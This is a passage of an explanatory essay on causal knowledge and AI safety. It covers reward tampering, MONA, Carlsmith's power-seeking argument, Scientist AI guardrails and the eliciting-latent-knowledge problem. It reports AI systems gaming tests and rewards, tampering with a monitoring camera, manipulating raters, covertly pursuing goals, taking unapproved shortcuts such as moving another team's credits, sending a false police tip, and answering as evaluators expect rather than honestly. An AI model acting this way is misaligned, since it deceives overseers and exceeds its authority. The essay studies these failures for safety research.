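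Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. This suggests GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

In another case, GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. It seems more likely that GPT-4 refused because the added sentence made the subject of the text clearer. It's hard to fix one outcome in a language model's prompt without changing something else.

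### The same knowledge with different objectives

Everitt and colleagues worked out how agents with different objectives would behave in the same small grid world. Each agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there, but the reward function they gave it mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the mistake. Other squares let the agent change its own reward function.

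| What the agent optimises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The rewards it will actually receive | Changes the reward function to reward both, then collects both |
| Its current reward function, taking into account that a correction would change its later choices | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, planning as if no correction would affect its later choices | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
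| The reward its designers intended, which it has to learn | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user and the one that accepts the correction start with the same mistaken reward function. They differ only in whether their planning accounts for how a correction would change their later choices. None of the remedies hides anything about how the grid works.

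The remedies assume, among other things, that nothing else in the environment responds to the agent's reward function. If people or other machines treated the agent differently because of what it was trying to achieve, it might still have a reason to change its reward function. Everitt and colleagues also note that preventing an agent from tampering with its reward does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward.

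That problem is serious in the rating example. "Seek finished tasks" is a safe objective there, but people use ratings because they have no simple way to measure whether a task is finished. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes ratings as a proxy, correlated with what people want but not the same thing. He argues that good ratings and good behaviour go together as long as the rater can understand what the system is doing. The link weakens when the system becomes too sophisticated for the rater to follow or can affect what the rater sees or wants.

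A proxy can also leave an agent indifferent between helping and manipulating. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a recommendation system gets utility whenever a user watches what it shows. The user watches anything that matches their taste and anything addictive. The system can see the user's taste, so matching it and showing addictive content both succeed every time, and neither the objective nor the causal model gives the system a reason to choose the helpful policy.

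### How far ahead the agent looks

In the original rating example, influence pays off immediately. Suppose instead that winning the rater over takes up one whole task, on which the agent gets a low rating. On each later task, the agent then has a 95% chance of a high rating. An agent that looks n tasks ahead compares two totals:

working throughout: 0.68n

winning the rater over first: 0.95(n − 1).

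At n = 3, the totals are 2.04 for working and 1.90 for winning the rater over first, so the agent works. At n = 4, they are 2.72 and 2.85, so it starts by winning the rater over. The two cases differ only in the agent's horizon, not in its causal model or objective.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action partly for the rewards that come later. Their method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

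the immediate reward + an overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn to take steps towards a distant result, but only steps that look sensible to the overseer. In the delayed-payoff example, winning the rater over earns a low rating on the first task, and an overseer who understood what the agent was doing would presumably not approve.

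Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model that wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. They graded the program with the model's own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward and wrote better programs. Both methods gave the same reward for each step. Both models tried the easy-test strategy during training, so the MONA model didn't avoid it through ignorance.

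In a grid world experiment, the agent could earn extra reward by interfering with the camera that monitored it. This interference became more likely as the agent's optimisation horizon was gradually lengthened. But when the overseer's approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do its task at all. A short horizon is therefore safe and useful only if the overseer's foresight is good enough to replace the agent's own.

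The MONA paper shows the difference with the same diagrams as *Agent Incentives*. When an ordinary reinforcement learning agent takes an action, it has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent may well know how to get a higher reward later, but its training gives it no incentive to do so.

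MONA wouldn't help in the original rating example, where the influence and the high rating occur in the same step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. The method also depends on the approval being a prediction. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based the approval on the measured outcome of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the unwanted strategies came back.

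MONA also reduces performance, because the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues present it as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones. MONA removes one reason for an agent to plan further ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent never will, because other parts of its training might supply another reason.

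### Conditions for a catastrophe

Carlsmith's argument concerns a much greater harm than misleading one rater, namely the possibility that AI systems permanently take power away from humanity. He considers systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means those models are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

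Two of these conditions involve causal knowledge. In Carlsmith's account, planning needs a model of what actions cause, and strategic awareness depends on how much of the world that model covers. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, plans in this sense, but its model covers only the board. The rating-seeking planner's model covers a little more of the world because it includes one person with some authority over the planner.

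A model without a planner doesn't meet the conditions. Carlsmith gives the example of a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request. It isn't an agentic planner unless it chose the plan to promote its own objectives. But a system that can only answer questions may still be an agentic planner if it selects its answers to achieve something.

Even a planner with all three properties might not seek power. Carlsmith argues that power-seeking depends on the combination of an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances. Most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because they would be unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He also allows that training might produce planners that never consider seeking power, even when it would serve their objectives, but he doubts this would be easy, since such a planner would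 have to keep overlooking something its own model implies.

The trial-and-error learner does harm without planning, which seems to conflict with this account, but it can only learn to do things that it has the chance to repeat. It can influence a rater 100 times and average the results, but if it kept trying to take over a company or a country, people would notice the early failures and stop it. A causal model is much more important for harm that an agent must achieve on its first or second attempt, and Carlsmith's conditions are about harm of that kind.

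A causal model is therefore close to necessary for the worst outcomes, though some lesser ones can occur without it. It isn't sufficient for either. The agent also needs an objective that causing harm would advance, enough power to act on it, and a planning horizon long enough to include the benefit.

### Separating the ingredients in language model agents

Two studies from 2026 varied some of these ingredients in language model agents. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that giving an agent an explicit long-term goal increased its tendency to pursue that goal covertly the most, while hints about strategy mainly helped it act on its reasoning about doing so.

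Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud-computing budget was about to run out, and the agent could cover the gap by moving credits from another team without the required approval. The researchers wrote eight versions of each task and ran every model three times on each version, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of runs. The table shows five of the versions.

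| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut useful but forbidden | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 1.9% |
| Shortcut useful and permitted | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The agents almost never took the shortcut when it was useless, and they took it most often when nothing else would complete the task. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. A planner would behave this way, but so might a learner whose training had rewarded it for completing tasks by whatever route worked. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded the agents' behavior but not the reasons for it, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

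Differences in causal knowledge don't seem to explain which models took the shortcut. When the official procedure in the budget task was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved the other team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. GPT-5.5 is presumably capable enough to predict what the transfer would do. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 took a shortcut in any version, while two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases.

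In a follow-up, the researchers reran the Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts had been most common, with the official procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. None of these changes removed the shortcut or the models' knowledge of its effects. The samples are small, and newer models have since come out.

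## Harm from systems that get causes wrong

A system can also cause harm when it predicts well but misjudges what an action will do. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

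Some made-up numbers for 1,000 patients show how a correct prediction becomes a harmful rule.

| | Usual care | Deaths under usual care | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with asthma | Intensive care | 5% | 25% |
| 900 other patients | Ordinary ward | 10% | 11% |

A model trained on the records learns the third column, and every figure in it is right. Now suppose the hospital needs to free 100 beds and sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk. Those are the patients with asthma, and 25 of them die instead of 5. If the hospital had sent home 100 of the others, there would have been one extra death instead of 20. The decision called for

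P(death | asthma, do(home)) = 0.25,

but the model supplied

P(death | asthma) = 0.05.

This error can occur without a confounder. Asthma does lead to fewer deaths in this hospital, because patients with asthma get intensive care. The mistake is to use that lower death rate to justify sending them home, where they don't get that care. Testing the model on more records wouldn't expose the problem, because those patients had the same care. Retraining wouldn't fix it either. After the first deaths at home, a retrained model would predict a high risk for patients with asthma, and the hospital would go back to admitting them. Their death rate would then fall to 5%, and the next model would recommend sending them home again.

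The researchers decided not to use the most accurate of the original models, a neural network. They had spotted the asthma rule in a different, readable model, and the network might have learned the same rule and others like it without anyone noticing. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that also learned the pattern but let doctors delete or change it. Deleting it only partly fixes the problem. With the numbers above, a model that ignored asthma would give everyone the average risk of 9.5%, still far below the 25% that matters.

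### Braking when the brake light is on

The pneumonia model only made predictions, and a doctor could overrule them. A system that acts can have the same fault. In imitation learning, a network learns a task by predicting what an expert would do at each moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video of a human driver. If the video shows a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the network learns to brake when the light is on. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well.

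Training favours relying on the brake light because doing so produces few errors on recorded driving. Suppose the driver brakes five times in 1,000 frames of video, for 20 frames each time. A network that uses the light to repeat what the driver did in the previous frame is right in 990 frames, missing only the five where braking starts and the five where it ends. A network that responds to pedestrians but is slightly early or late might get 980 right, so it scores worse. On the road, the first network never brakes, because it brakes only if the light is already on, and the light comes on only when the network brakes.

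To test this, de Haan and colleagues used five standard control tasks, including driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari game Pong. For each task, they trained two copies of the same network on the same expert demonstrations. One copy also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both copies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations not used in training. But when performing the task, the copy with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, it scored lower even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

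The extra information in these tests was artificial, so the paper also cites another group's experiment in a realistic driving game. Some networks in that experiment could see where the car had been, which is surely useful to a driver.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

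The network with more information again predicted better but drove worse. The number of collisions varied a lot, so the distance is the more reliable result.

De Haan and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, a model needs the right causal graph to predict the expert's actions correctly under interventions. This anticipates Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem, which assumes only good decisions rather than correct predictions under interventions.

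### Finding the real cause by driving

The remedy was to let the network act and measure how well it did. De Haan and colleagues first trained a single network to perform the task with any subset of its inputs hidden. For a car with two inputs, the pedestrian and the light, there are four subsets. The network drives with each subset hidden, and it earns the most total reward when it sees the pedestrian but not the light. This is an intervention because the light now depends on the network's own choices rather than a competent driver's.

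De Haan and colleagues used 30 inputs for Pong, which gives 2³⁰ subsets, about a billion. They therefore assumed that each input raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, and estimated those amounts from a limited number of runs. In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, tens of runs closed most of the gap, and the method correctly separated the causes of the expert's actions from the distractions. A rival method needed about 1,500 runs to do as well at hopping. The researchers could also ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagreed, which helped in these two tasks but not in the Atari games.

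All this works in a simulator, where a car that fails to brake hurts nobody. On a real road, the car might have to hit somebody to reveal the error. Later work looked for less risky remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the case in which the misleading input is the previous action. Because that input is known in advance, the network never has to act during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues intervene only on the state in which a task begins, and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that really influences the expert, and they tested it on two simple control problems.

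Current agents still make this mistake, although in other forms. Xun's small language models often relied on a misleading correlation over experiments in the same prompt, and the ACED agents often failed to repair systems whose correlations were misleading. A language model agent also works from a transcript of its own earlier actions, much like the network that could see where the car had been. Reinforcement learning probably corrects some of this, since it rewards actions that work rather than actions that resemble an expert's, but only for the kinds of situation that come up in training.

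### A false tip about a murder

On the night of July 18, 2026, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed the incident in a report that October. According to the report, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages belonged to a police site that collects information about unsolved killings.

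The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. According to Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), the page didn't describe anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police found their website had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on.

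It is tempting to treat this as another case of a system that got causes wrong. A person who understood that detectives might spend days on an invented sighting wouldn't send one as an exercise. Anthropic's own reading points in this direction. Freedom Bunker reports that the company thinks the model was producing example content for its assignment and was not trying to deceive anyone in order to reach a goal. (The article is scathing about Anthropic, so it had little reason to make the company's explanation sound better than it was.)

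But that reading covers only what the model was trying to do, not what it expected to happen. The model may never have considered that somebody would receive the tip, or it may have wrongly concluded that the form led nowhere. Or it may have expected the police to receive the tip and sent it anyway, because the assignment called for a completed task. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

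One could tell these apart by experiment, which is how de Haan and colleagues found out what their networks relied on. A researcher would return the model to the moment before it sent the form, add a line to the page saying that detectives read every tip, and see what it does. If it doesn't send the tip, a missing or mistaken belief about the consequences is a good explanation. If it still sends the tip, the belief made no difference. There is reason not to assume the answer, since Anthropic has withdrawn an earlier explanation of this type, for a different model, after finding that changing the evidence barely affected the model's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous.

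Ignorance seems the least likely explanation for the tip. Claude Haiku 4.5 could presumably answer a question about where a tip on a police website goes, and it addressed its message to a reader who might reply. If the explanation has to do with consequences, the model more likely had the knowledge and didn't use it, like some of the agents that Qian and colleagues gave a simulator. In that case, a better causal model wouldn't have prevented the tip. The model's training or instructions also have to make it check what an action will do before taking it.

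Anthropic didn't need to settle this before it first responded. It ended the automated test that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future ones, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

### Which harms shrink with competence

Whether a better causal model makes a system safer depends on whether the system's objective penalizes the harm. The hospital in the earlier example, which has to free 100 beds, could use a system that minimizes deaths or one that minimizes costs. Intensive care is the most expensive kind of care. The table shows whom each system sends home and how many extra patients die.

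| | Seeks the fewest deaths | Seeks the lowest costs |
|---|---|---|
| Uses death rates under usual care | Patients with asthma: 20 extra deaths | Patients with asthma: 20 extra deaths |
| Knows what happens to patients sent home | Other patients: 1 extra death | Patients with asthma: 20 extra deaths |

Causal knowledge prevents 19 deaths in the first column and none in the second. The cost-cutting system could also do more damage if its causal model covered more of the world. It might predict which deaths would lead to an inquiry, keep those patients in hospital, and send home the ones with no family to complain. A version without this knowledge couldn't select patients this way, however much money it would save.

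So a system that gets better at predicting the effects of its own actions does less harm by failing at what it is supposed to achieve, such as curing patients or stopping for pedestrians. Better prediction in general isn't enough, as the driving networks show. But the system also does more harm that serves its objective. This includes manipulating the people who supervise it, as the planner that sought high ratings did, and any other harmful action that has to work the first time.

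A side effect that the objective neither rewards nor penalises is harder to classify. If the false tip was such a side effect, a more knowledgeable model with the same objective would have sent it too, and might have made it convincing enough to get past the spam filter. But a model trained to avoid harming bystanders needs causal knowledge to do so, since it can't avoid effects it doesn't foresee.

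Mistakes about causes are also easier to detect than bad objectives. A car that waits for its own brake light fails on its first drive, so it wouldn't be released. The error in the asthma rule is harder to catch, particularly if the hospital doesn't track patients after they go home, but a small trial would reveal it. Trials are less useful for detecting a bad objective in a competent system, because the system may behave well until the trial ends, as the planner that sought ratings did under the automatic check.

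Total harm can rise even if competence makes failures rarer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes tests in which researchers wrote the start of the model's response. Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%. At the time, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong. If failures become half as common but each does three times the damage, the expected damage rises by 50%. People also tend to give a system more to do and check it less once it has stopped making obvious mistakes.

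The systems in this section that misjudge causes at least have a known remedy. The hospital could run a careful, closely monitored trial to learn what happens to patients at home, and the system designed to minimize deaths would then change its recommendation. The same results would not change the cost-cutting system's recommendation.

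## A predictor without goals: the Scientist AI proposal

A causal model does nothing until someone uses it to pursue an objective, so developers could try to build the model without the objective. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would only estimate probabilities, much like the system in the rating example that only answered questions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, conceived the idea, and his Montreal organisation LawZero is developing it.

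The proposal describes three "pillars" of agency: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would keep intelligence and restrict the other two.

### Weighing causal theories

The design has two parts. The first, the world model, is a neural network that proposes causal theories to explain the data. Short theories that fit the data well get the most weight:

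weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory).

The second part, the inference machine, is a network that answers questions by approximating an average over the theories:

P(answer | question) = the sum of weight × P(answer | question, theory) over all theories.

The hospital with the misleading asthma records shows the effect of averaging. One theory is that asthma protects pneumonia patients, so 5% of those with asthma would die if sent home. Another is that intensive care protects them, so 25% would die if sent home. The records fit both theories equally well. Ordinary training might settle on the first and confidently predict 5%. If the two theories are equally short, their average prediction is 15%, and a safety rule that blocks any plan with a risk above 10% would keep the patients in hospital.

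The result depends on the preference for short theories, though. If the first theory were two bits shorter, it would get four times the weight. The average would then be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%, and the rule would let the patients go home.

Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works usually takes far less information than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. Once the system has a good world model, it can generate as much practice data for the inference machine as its computers allow. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

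Most of the training data would be text, and much of what people write is false. The system would therefore store a sentence X as "someone wrote X", treat "X is true" as one possible cause of the writing, and assign that possibility its own probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this approach also removes the incentive to imitate the deceptive or self-preserving behaviour found in human writing.

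One intended use of the predictor is as a guardrail on agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The paper recommends combining the predictor with independent checks.

### A planner in a few lines of code

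Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user writes a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the results in the next question.

In the rating example, the program queries the predictor twice, once for the chance of a high rating if it does the work (68%) and once for the chance if it influences the rater (86%). It then picks the action with the higher chance. Longer plans take more queries, since five steps with ten options each make 100,000 possible plans. The program could avoid most of that search by querying what a skilled agent would do.

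Richens and Everitt's converse theorem supports this objection because it shows that one causal model can serve any objective. If the predictor's causal model is complete enough to guide good decisions, it is also useful to a planner with a bad goal.

In response, Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers and refuse any that carry too high a risk. This works only while the people running the system choose to use the screening, and anyone with their own copy could leave it out. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures aren't enough here and also call for laws and treaties.

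An advantage of the design is that any objective is written in a program people can read, instead of being encoded in a network's weights. That advantage shrinks if the program uses the predictor to predict what a skilled agent would do, because most of the planning then happens inside the predictor.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction can affect what it predicts. For example, Scientist AI might publish the probability that a bank will fail. If the figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 20%. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99%. A forecast of either 20% or 99% would therefore be correct if published.

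A system that learned from the accuracy of its published forecasts would come to favour 99%, because the expected squared error would be 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01, compared with 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a forecast of 20%. It would learn to ruin the bank even though nobody had given it a goal beyond accuracy.

The 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, for example because the computer deleted it immediately. For the bank, this gives a single answer, 20%. In other cases, publishing the answer would make it wrong, as when a forecast of heavy traffic persuades drivers to stay at home.

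Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, treat publication as an intervention instead. The predictor estimates the chance of failure for each figure q that the system might publish. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a figure that stays correct after publication:

q = P(failure | do(publish q)).

The scaffold finds both 20% and 99% and chooses between them by written rules, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the problem of multiple consistent answers then arises in the scaffold, not in the predictor. The system still influences whether the bank survives, but through a rule that somebody chose and others can audit.

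Richens and Everitt's theorems don't bear on this objection, because they assume that an agent's decisions leave the relevant parts of the environment unchanged.

### Could training for accuracy produce goals?

The 2026 paper's main defence against unwanted goals is a rule called consequence invariance. The developers fix the training data in advance, and training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people see its answers. The rule also bars them from choosing the version that proves most accurate in use, because that could select one whose forecasts of bank failures cause those failures. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

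A goal might also arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a theory with a hidden agenda would be outweighed by theories without one, because describing the agenda takes extra bits. Ten extra bits would divide the theory's weight by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Their argument about the inference machine is looser. They say that a network with limited computing power would have none to spare for scheming.

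The 2026 paper adds a theorem. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the risk of some specified harm by more than a set limit. At every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups by how far they are from the ideal probabilities, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

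The proof takes only a few lines, because the paper assumes that a finite C exists. The hard part is showing that C × R is small, and for that the paper offers arguments rather than measurements. For C, the argument is that training under consequence invariance has no reason to seek out dangerous predictors. For R, it is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a guardrail oversees a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would take 100 bad replies to each. The guardrail would have to approve all 10,000. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

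0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors would probably be far from independent. If one predictor in 1,000 had learned that flattery never hurts anyone, it might approve all 10,000 replies for that reason, and the share would be 1 in 1,000. The networks that learned to brake when the brake light was on failed in this way, repeating a single mistake about causes. The paper requires training to include many questions about safety, which should penalize such mistakes, but only experiments can show how common the mistakes would be.

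Small risks can also accumulate. The guardrail checks each answer separately, by how much it raises the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. If ten answers each raise the log-odds by 0.3 and the effects add up, a 1% risk becomes 17%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that the whole series of permitted answers would be safe if the probabilities were ideal.

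The theorem that one causal model serves any objective doesn't help settle this dispute, because it is about what an agent can work out from such a model, not whether training might give the predictor an objective.

### Competing with agents

A safe predictor won't prevent much harm if everyone uses agents instead. Agents carry out tasks and choose what to investigate. In the ACED tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered ready-made causal questions almost perfectly but hardly ever repaired a failing system, which suggests that a predictor's users would still have most of the work to do.

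Bengio and colleagues reply that an additional network could propose experiments, favouring those that would best distinguish between the leading theories. They also argue that much of science doesn't need an agent, and give protein structure prediction as an example.

If people use agents anyway, the predictor could serve as a guardrail. The 2025 proposal requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that it is unclear why anyone would use an untrusted system if a trustworthy one of equal ability exists. Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by suggesting that a Scientist AI could be deliberately turned into an agent and fitted with guardrails, as a starting point for stronger guarantees. But the 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

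Richens and Everitt's theorem gives some support to the case for a predictor, because a good causal model already contains what an agent would need to know to choose well. The theorem doesn't show whether a predictor would be as quick, cheap or popular as an agent. The 2026 paper argues that Scientist AI should lose none of a language model's predictive power, since relabelling text as "someone wrote X" removes no information, but it reports no experiments to confirm this.

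So far Scientist AI is mainly a design. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) outlines a version in which a generator produces ideas and a neutral estimator evaluates them. The safety paper lists requirements for relabelling the training text but gives no finished method. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. One of LawZero's published experiments showed that existing language models can detect when researchers disturb their activations, but it didn't test the new design.

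### The jammed wind gauge

A guardrail is useful only if it accurately reports the information it has. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its overseers can't check. Richens and Everitt later worked on this problem with three colleagues in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

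The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather using a station's reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The AI learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". Suppose its reward depends on the real weather, as measured at another station. A robustly capable agent, in the sense of the 2024 theorem, would stop repeating "no wind" and infer the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is.

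In a version of the example with no second station, the developers mark the answers using the same gauge, which works perfectly throughout training. Two very different agents would then get full marks.

| | Windy day, gauge working | Windy day, gauge jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its own best guess | "Wind" | "Wind", if the other measurements suggest it |
| Gives the answer the developers would mark correct | "Wind" | "No wind" |

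The paper calls the second agent an evaluation simulator. It may have correctly inferred that the wind is blowing, but it answers "no wind" because the developers, who don't know about the jam, would trust the gauge.

The paper calls an answer honest if the agent considers it the most likely one, and truthful if it is correct. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, his calls are honest but not truthful when the linesmen are wrong. For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answer and the true answer are the same. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train an honest agent.

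Two theorems show how this can fail. In the first, if the evaluators make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the gauge jammed in every frost and the developers never noticed, an agent would get more reward by answering "no wind" on frosty days.

In the second theorem, the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some under a shift that training didn't include. If the training method doesn't favor some agents over others when all are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof relies on the kind of tie shown in the table. Both agents give the best possible answers in every training condition, so no amount of feedback on their answers can distinguish them.

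The "impossibility" in the title refers to guaranteeing that training produces an honest agent. The theorem doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong, so a method that produced an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with it. The paper also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Without these assumptions the problem would probably be harder, because it might not be clear what an honest answer is.

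A solution has to make training distinguish an agent that gives its best guess from one that simulates its evaluators. Developers could deliberately jam the gauge during training and grade the answers using another instrument. An agent that simulated evaluators who trusted the gauge would then lose marks, but one that simulated evaluators who missed some other fault would not. The paper suggests feedback based on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, since two agents that behave alike may still differ internally. Networks may also learn to give their best guess more readily than to simulate an evaluator, or the reverse.

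The paper states that its results also apply to Scientist AI, but the fit isn't perfect because nobody would grade Scientist AI's answers. Its data would record that the gauge showed "no wind", and "the wind blew" would be a hidden cause that also had to explain fallen branches and cancelled ferries. A predictor that took "the wind blew" to mean "the gauge showed wind" would explain the branches and ferries badly. Bengio and colleagues make a similar, general argument in their 2026 paper. They also want the predictor to state the reasons behind its harder answers and give each reason a probability, which is used to calculate the final estimate. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the network could hold beliefs that it never states.

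### What an agent's record settles

Overseers who can't rely on an agent's answers could try to predict its actions from its past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues worked out when such predictions are possible. They call an agent weakly predictable under a shift in its environment if an observer can rule out at least one of its decisions. The observer can do this only if some other decision is better under every causal model that fits the agent's training.

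Suppose a new drug will give every patient healthy blood pressure, which 90% of patients in training already had. Of all patients given the first treatment, 30% had healthy blood pressure and recovered. For the second treatment, the figure was 70%. The new drug changes nothing for patients who already had healthy blood pressure. The other 10% might all recover or all fail to, which gives a range of possible recovery rates for each treatment. In the second row of the table, only half the patients in training had healthy blood pressure, and the share of all patients who had it and recovered was 15% for the first treatment and 40% for the second.

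| Healthy blood pressure in training | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of patients | 30% to 40% | 70% to 80% |
| 50% of patients | 15% to 65% | 40% to 90% |

In the first row, an AI that wants patients to recover and whose beliefs fit its training will not choose the first treatment. In the second row, the ranges overlap, so it might choose either treatment, depending on what it believes about patients whose blood pressure was unhealthy.

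Even the firm prediction depends on the agent's objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that Bellot and colleagues allow the agent's objective to differ somewhat from the intended one, but only if the two stay correlated under the shift. An AI that wanted its supervisor's approval might choose the first treatment in either row if the supervisor preferred it.

### Extracting the model instead

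Richens and Everitt hoped that overseers could extract a capable agent's causal model and inspect it. Their procedure avoids the difficulty in the blood pressure example because the observer sees what the agent decides under each new shift instead of guessing from its training record. But the observer still has to know the agent's objective.

If the weather reporter is an evaluation simulator, it answers "no wind" whenever the gauge is jammed. An observer who assumed it was trying to give correct answers would conclude that, in its causal model, jamming the gauge stops the wind. That error is easy to spot, but in a model of an unfamiliar chemical process, a similar false causal arrow could be mistaken for a discovery.

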